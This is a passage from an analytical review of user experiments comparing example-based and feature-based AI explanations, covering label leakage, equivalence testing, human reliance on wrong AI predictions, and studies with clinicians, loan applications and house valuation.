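Label leakage could produce both results. Two neighbours of the same species reveal the AI's answer to anyone who can identify them, even without labels. If only one neighbour belongs to the species the AI chose, a participant has to guess between two candidates. Heatmaps don't reveal the AI's answer this way, so participants who saw them could do little better than identify the bird themselves and assume that the AI agreed, which works only when the AI is right. Consistent with this, accuracy fell 37.2 points more with heatmaps than with examples when the AI was wrong.

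The paper does not say whether participants still had the reference photographs. If they did, they could match an unlabelled neighbour to a species by eye; otherwise, they would have had to remember the species from the first part. Leakage of the AI's answer was not a problem in the first part, because every group saw that answer.

Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the AI's answer does not show that participants understood why the AI gave it. They also treat the results as evidence that examples make a model more interpretable without improving reliance. Leakage could explain this pattern, because knowing which species the AI named helps participants predict its answer but doesn't help them decide whether it was right. Testing a group that saw only two random photographs of the predicted species would show how much of the effect comes from leakage.

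The effects of quality and correctness also cannot be separated from the peculiarities of the bird in each photograph, because each combination had only one photograph. The reported margins of error reflect differences between participants, not between photographs. The quality rating is also flawed because it depends only on the neighbours, and a heatmap does not become worse when the second-nearest training photograph shows another species.

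### Are the two styles equally good?

Casolin and colleagues set no equivalence margin in advance, so any test of equivalence now can only illustrate how much the data could show. The change in accuracy was 7.3 points with examples (standard deviation 13.3) and 4.1 points with heatmaps (10.1). With 70 and 71 people, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{13.3^2}{70} + \frac{10.1^2}{71}} \approx 2.0$$

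The 90 percent interval for the 3.2-point difference therefore runs from −0.1 to 6.5 points. The table uses a 5-point margin for this and three other comparisons.

| Comparison of the change in accuracy | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples minus heatmap | 3.2 | −0.1 to 6.5 | no | no |
| Examples minus no explanation | 0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | no | yes |
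| Heatmap minus no explanation | −3.1 | −6.1 to −0.1 | no | no |
| Both styles minus examples | −1.8 | −5.3 to 1.7 | no | no |

The experiment does not show that either examples or heatmaps led to a larger improvement, or that the two were equivalent. Examples could be more than 6 points better than heatmaps, or no better. The only pair that passes the equivalence test is examples and no explanation, where extra corrections and extra lost answers seem to have cancelled out.

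A margin of 5 points is already generous. The AI's answers alone improved accuracy by 7.2 points, so two explanation styles could count as equivalent even if one removed more than two thirds of that benefit. Even with this margin, an experimenter would need about 96 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence if examples and heatmaps were truly equal, and about 530 per group if the true difference were 3.2 points.

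These figures cover only the 12 photographs that everyone saw. Each photograph accounts for 8.3 percentage points of a participant's accuracy, more than the difference between the two explanation styles, so the ranking could change with other birds.

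## What other user experiments found and why they disagree

Casolin and colleagues tried to match what their two displays contained. Most researchers who compare explanation styles have not, and their results conflict.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) found that feature scores had stronger positive effects on nurses and physicians than counterfactuals or rules did. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between explanation styles when people judged loan applications. Two older experiments favoured examples, which helped people make better decisions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) and better predict a model's output in *LEAFAGE*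 (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018).

These experiments used the same names for quite different displays.

| Experiment | Feature-based display | Example-based display | Better result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Scores for 5 to 7 measurements | Counterfactual changing 3 to 5 measurements | Feature scores |
| Cau and Spano | SHAP scores as bars | Three neighbours with the AI's predictions, or three counterfactuals | Neither, in the planned test |
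| Chen and colleagues | LIME scores as bars or coloured words | Two neighbours with the AI's predictions and the correct answers | Examples |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Importance scores without signs | Five similar houses from each predicted class | Examples |

### Examples that revealed the AI's mistakes

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions. Half used census records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and 73 percent had a graduate degree.

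Each participant first made 16 decisions alone. They then saw the same 16 cases with the AI's predictions, eight with LIME scores and eight with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. The AI was right on 10 of the 16. Each neighbour was shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so participants could see whether the AI had been wrong about similar cases.

Working alone, people were right 61.1 percent of the time about income and 60.0 percent about professions. The table gives their overall accuracy with the AI and compares their decisions before and after they saw it. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of decisions.

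| Task | Explanation | Accuracy with AI (%) | AI right: alone, then with AI (%) | AI wrong: alone, then with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Feature scores | 60.6 ± 4.2 | 74, 86 | 36, 18 |
| | Examples | 71.1 ± 2.9 | 72, 91 | 46, 38 |
| Biographies | Feature scores | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 72, 89 | 44, 23 |
| | Examples | 71.2 ± 4.6 | 63, 85 | 51, 49 |

People adopted many of the AI's right answers whether they saw feature scores or examples. They also adopted many of its wrong answers when they saw feature scores, but with examples they did better than either they or the AI did alone.

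Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They compared each type of explanation with working alone but did not compare the two types with each other. The improvement with examples was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but only marginal for income (p = 0.07). No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the feature scores led people to accept wrong answers or whether the predictions alone would have.

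The paper's counts also help show why examples did better. When the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, it was always wrong about the case in question too, and people nearly always rejected its answer. The next table covers only the cases that the AI got wrong.

| What participants saw | Right decisions, income | Right decisions, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 7 of 39 (18%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
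| Examples, AI wrong about both neighbours | 11 of 13 (85%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Examples, AI right about at least one neighbour | 4 of 26 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

In the income task, examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes only when the AI had been wrong about both neighbours. In the biography task, examples still had some advantage without those cases. The cases may also have differed in difficulty, since people working alone were right on 8 of the 10 biographies in the middle row.

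In the income task, a participant who accepted the AI's answer unless it was wrong about both neighbours would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than the actual participants were. So the whole improvement could have come from the information in the example display about how often the AI fails on similar cases, which LIME scores do not show.

Chen and colleagues partly checked how informative the examples were, finding that copying the nearest neighbour's correct answer would have given 63 percent accuracy for income and 60 percent for biographies. They did not measure how well an ideal reader could do with each full display. To test whether explanation style matters, an experimenter could show the feature-score group the AI's record on the same two neighbours, but not the neighbours themselves.

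### How intuition entered the decisions

The think-aloud recordings suggest that ease of use mattered too. Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people overrode the AI. Some were confident in their own answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Others used their knowledge of the features to find fault with the explanation. The rest noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as the AI's mistakes on both neighbours.

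Feature scores seemed to interfere with the first of these. The coloured words in the biographies caught people's attention before they read the text, and one participant said the highlights made them "think less". With examples, people could judge the case first and look at the neighbours afterwards.

The counts for biographies fit this account. When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 7 of 17 cases with feature scores and 15 of 20 with examples. If we exclude the example cases where the AI was wrong about both neighbours, people still kept their answer in 8 of 12. These numbers are small, but the AI's visible mistakes cannot be the whole explanation here.

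People also learned about the subject from the examples. One participant noticed that a neighbouring biography mentioned the same organisation, realised that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher. Feature scores could have highlighted the organisation's name but not shown what kind of people worked there.

Participants' preferences did not match their results. Eleven preferred feature scores, but seven of them had made better decisions with examples. Ten preferred examples and five had no preference.

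*Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated both tasks with 14 language models in place of people. In the income task, the models' ranking of the three conditions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, but only four models reproduced it exactly. An exact match is a poor test here, because people's accuracy without help and with feature scores differed by only half a percentage point. In the biography task, the models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. These results weakly support the original finding, and they don't explain why people did better with examples.

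### Examples without the correct answers

Cau and Spano took inspiration from this example-based display but left out the correct answers. Participants saw the three most similar past loan applications, each with the AI's prediction. They could see whether the AI made the same prediction for similar applicants, but not whether those predictions were correct.

The 288 participants were divided about equally among six groups. Four groups each saw the AI's prediction with a different kind of explanation: neighbours, SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. A fifth group saw the prediction alone, and the sixth had no AI. After eight practice applications with feedback, everyone judged eight more, and the AI was right on five of these.

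Cau and Spano expected feature scores to produce the highest accuracy. Feature scores and counterfactuals both seemed to help (p = 0.035 and p = 0.015), but neither result met the 0.01 threshold they had set to account for multiple tests. Neighbours showed no such effect.

They nonetheless conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature scores did not, based partly on a later analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong predictions. In that analysis, counterfactuals seem to have multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. But in the planned test, the estimated effects of the two explanations were almost identical, 0.39 and 0.34 in log-odds, each with a standard error of 0.16, so the experiment doesn't show that either is better. It does suggest that two example-based methods, neighbours and counterfactuals,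 can differ from each other as much as example-based and feature-based explanations do.

The AI's stated confidence mattered more than any explanation. The odds that people agreed with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the AI's confidence was high. Yet among the eight test applications, the AI was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones. Every group with an AI saw these misleading confidence levels, which may have hidden differences between the explanations.

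An earlier study by Wang and Yin also found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature scores did. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because the two studies chose examples differently. Wang and Yin always showed one example with the same prediction as the input and one with a different prediction, and the model had predicted both correctly, so participants could not have learned that it often failed on similar cases.

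Showing the correct answers is thus a good explanation for why examples helped in one experiment and not in the other two. But none of the three varied only whether participants saw those answers. Cau and Spano also used a different task, had many more participants, and did not ask them to think aloud. A direct test would give two groups the same neighbours and show the correct answers to only one group.

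Other results fit this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong predictions with prototypes than with feature scores, although prototypes do not reveal mistakes on nearby cases. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the input, which may have made poor matches easier to notice. In a stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe, people followed a confident but wrong AI more often with examples than with feature scores or rules.

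### Two displays from one linear model

The feature scores and examples that LEAFAGE produces do not contain the same information, even though both come from the same linear model.

To explain a prediction for an input $z$, LEAFAGE finds the closest training case that the original model puts in the other class. It gathers training cases of both classes around that point and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for them. With $w$ as the linear model's weights, the importance of feature $i$ is $|w_i z_i|$. The method then ranks each training case $t$ by its dissimilarity to the input:

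$$b(t) = |w \cdot t - w \cdot z| \times \lVert t - z \rVert$$

The first factor measures how differently the linear model scores the two cases, and the second measures how far apart their features are. LEAFAGE shows the cases with the smallest product of the two factors.

LEAFAGE would give income an importance of 34, debt 28 and years in the job 12 if it were applied to the refused loan with the bank's own weights of 1, −2 and 3. Income ranks first here, whereas debt had the largest SHAP score, because SHAP compares the applicant with an average and LEAFAGE does not. LEAFAGE also takes absolute values, so a reader cannot tell that debt counts against the applicant.

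The dissimilarity is 1 × √2, or about 1.4, for past applicant A and 2 × √3, or about 3.5, for B. An applicant with 10 thousand more income and 5 thousand more debt than the refused applicant would be a perfect match in LEAFAGE, with a dissimilarity of zero, because the bank's model gives both a score of 38.

Adhikari and colleagues tested the method on people who imagined they were buying a house. An AI used five features to label each house as low or high in value. The 86 participants who passed the attention checks saw 40 houses with no explanation, with feature scores, with examples or with both. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and then predicted the AI's label for another, similar house.

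| Explanation | Rating: "I understand" the prediction | Score for predicting the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature scores | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Examples | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

People felt they understood the AI better with feature scores than with no explanation, but they predicted its output significantly worse. The other three scores did not differ significantly. An experiment that collected only ratings would have made feature scores look helpful.

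Most of the gap between examples and feature scores must come from how people used the scores, not from missing information. An ideal reader could have ignored the scores and done as well as with no explanation, yet performance fell from 8.40 with no explanation to 7.20 with feature scores. Participants said it was hard to work out what value of a feature would change the prediction. Scores without signs would make this especially hard, and some people may have guessed the wrong direction.

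Examples exceeded no explanation by the remaining 0.43 points, which could reflect useful information or chance. Adhikari and colleagues suspect their test was too easy for any explanation to help much. They did not measure what each display revealed about the AI. They checked how closely their linear models matched several classifiers, but not the type participants saw, so inaccurate scores may have contributed to the poor result.

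This experiment measured forward simulation, which is how well people predict an AI's output, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the decisions people made with an AI's help. Examples did better in both experiments, but the two tested different claims, because Buçinca and colleagues found that success at predicting an AI does not reliably carry over to decisions made with its help.

### Expertise and the outcome measured

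The experiment with clinicians favoured feature scores, but it measured a different outcome from the other experiments. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had classed as at high risk of deteriorating. The feature scores came from Integrated Gradients, which measures how much each value changes the prediction relative to a baseline patient. The counterfactuals replaced some of the patient's measurements with another patient's until the predicted risk fell below a threshold.

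The clinicians rated how much each explanation increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it, and whether they understood the explanation itself. They also ranked the five measurements they thought best indicated the patient's risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. Feature scores had the strongest effects on every outcome. Nearly half the clinicians preferred to see several types of explanation together.

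The ranking task suited feature scores. Their display listed the measurements with the five largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. It gave a score for each measurement, which nearly answered the ranking question. The counterfactuals named 3.8 measurements on average and did not rank them.

Brown and colleagues did not measure how much information the displays contained. They also did not test whether any explanation helps clinicians reject a wrong prediction, because an expert had confirmed that all five patients seemed to be at high risk. A rise in trust therefore shows that an explanation was convincing, but not that it helped anyone tell good predictions from bad ones.

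*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians and suggests that the choice of outcome matters more widely. In several of the studies, example-based explanations and explanations based on medical concepts were associated with improvements in both ratings and objective measures. Feature scores were more often associated with better ratings, while their effect on decisions was less clear. This fits Brown and colleagues' findings, since their outcomes were mostly ratings.

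Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. The studies also covered different diseases, image types and explanation methods, so the review cannot show that style caused the pattern.

Feature scores may also work better for experts because experts can check them against what they know. A physician who sees that a high respiratory rate raised the predicted risk can judge whether that makes sense, but someone without medical knowledge may only be able to accept it. Cau and Spano report that Wang and Yin found feature scores helped understanding and well-placed trust the most when people had some knowledge of the subject. Examples with correct answers require less knowledge, because readers can spot the AI's mistakes without knowing why it made them.

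Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that examples help people with little knowledge, but it is unconvincing. They picked the five participants who had done worst alone and found that their accuracy rose from 43.8 to 52.5 percent with examples. People chosen for a poor result on 16 decisions tend to do better the next time, because part of the poor result was bad luck. The same five people's results with feature scores would have been a useful comparison.

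### Adding feature effects to examples

A neighbour is hard to use when it differs from the input in several ways at once, as applicants A and B did. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Comparables XAI* by borrowing a method from property valuers, who start from the known price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference.

Suppose a similar house is worth $500,000, and the house being valued has 500 more square feet and is three miles farther from the city centre. If 1,000 square feet add $20,000 and each mile subtracts $5,000, the adjustments give an estimate of $500,000 + $10,000 − $15,000 = $495,000. (The paper uses the same figures but gets $505,000 because of a sign error.) The similar house is an example-based explanation, and the adjustments work like feature scores measured from that house instead of from an average.

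Fixed rates can be wrong when the AI's model is not linear. Suppose the AI values each square foot at $70 up to 2,000 square feet and at $30 beyond that. Going from 1,500 to 2,500 square feet then adds $35,000 + $15,000 = $50,000, but applying the smaller house's rate throughout would give $70,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the path from the neighbour to the input into short steps, each with its own rates, and show the intermediate cases as a series of counterfactuals.

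They compared this display with three others: the neighbours alone, the neighbours with a linear model fitted to them, and the neighbours with a single linear adjustment each. The stepwise adjustments reproduced the AI's predictions most faithfully, and people were also most accurate with them.

This experiment comes closer than the others to checking how much information each display gives, because the researchers measured how faithful each one was to the AI. Differences in information can also explain the result, since neighbours alone do not show how much each difference is worth, and the stepwise display shows this most accurately. The result shows that adding feature effects can make examples more useful, but not that people find one style easier than the other. Some participants in the study by Chen and colleagues had asked for something similar, such as the effect of each difference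 between the neighbour and the case.

Adding a second explanation does not always help. With LEAFAGE, people given both feature-based and example-based explanations predicted the AI's decisions no better than people given only examples. Some said they felt overwhelmed and looked at just one of the two. *Comparables XAI* instead builds the feature effects into the comparison with the neighbour, so readers do not have to connect two separate displays.

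### Persuasion and attention

Some experiments measure how convincing an explanation is. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes one by Herlocker and colleagues, which compared 21 explanations for film recommendations by asking participants how likely they were to see the film. Explanations based on nearest neighbours scored highest, slightly ahead of those based on features such as actors and awards. But an explanation that persuaded people to see a film they would dislike would score as well as one that helped them choose, so the ranking doesn't show how much people learned.

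Explanations that merely persuade people to follow the AI can also appear to improve their decisions when the AI is usually right, as random highlighting did in Lai and Tan's experiment. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Cau and Spano avoided much of this problem by including many wrong predictions. In both, the AI was right on 62.5 percent of test cases, although the underlying models were right about 75 to 83 percent of the time on other data.

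People may also improve without using the explanation. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* often skimmed the explanations but still did better with the AI's help. That study presented the same feature scores as highlighting, a longer text and a bar chart, so the information was equal across formats, but all three were feature-based.
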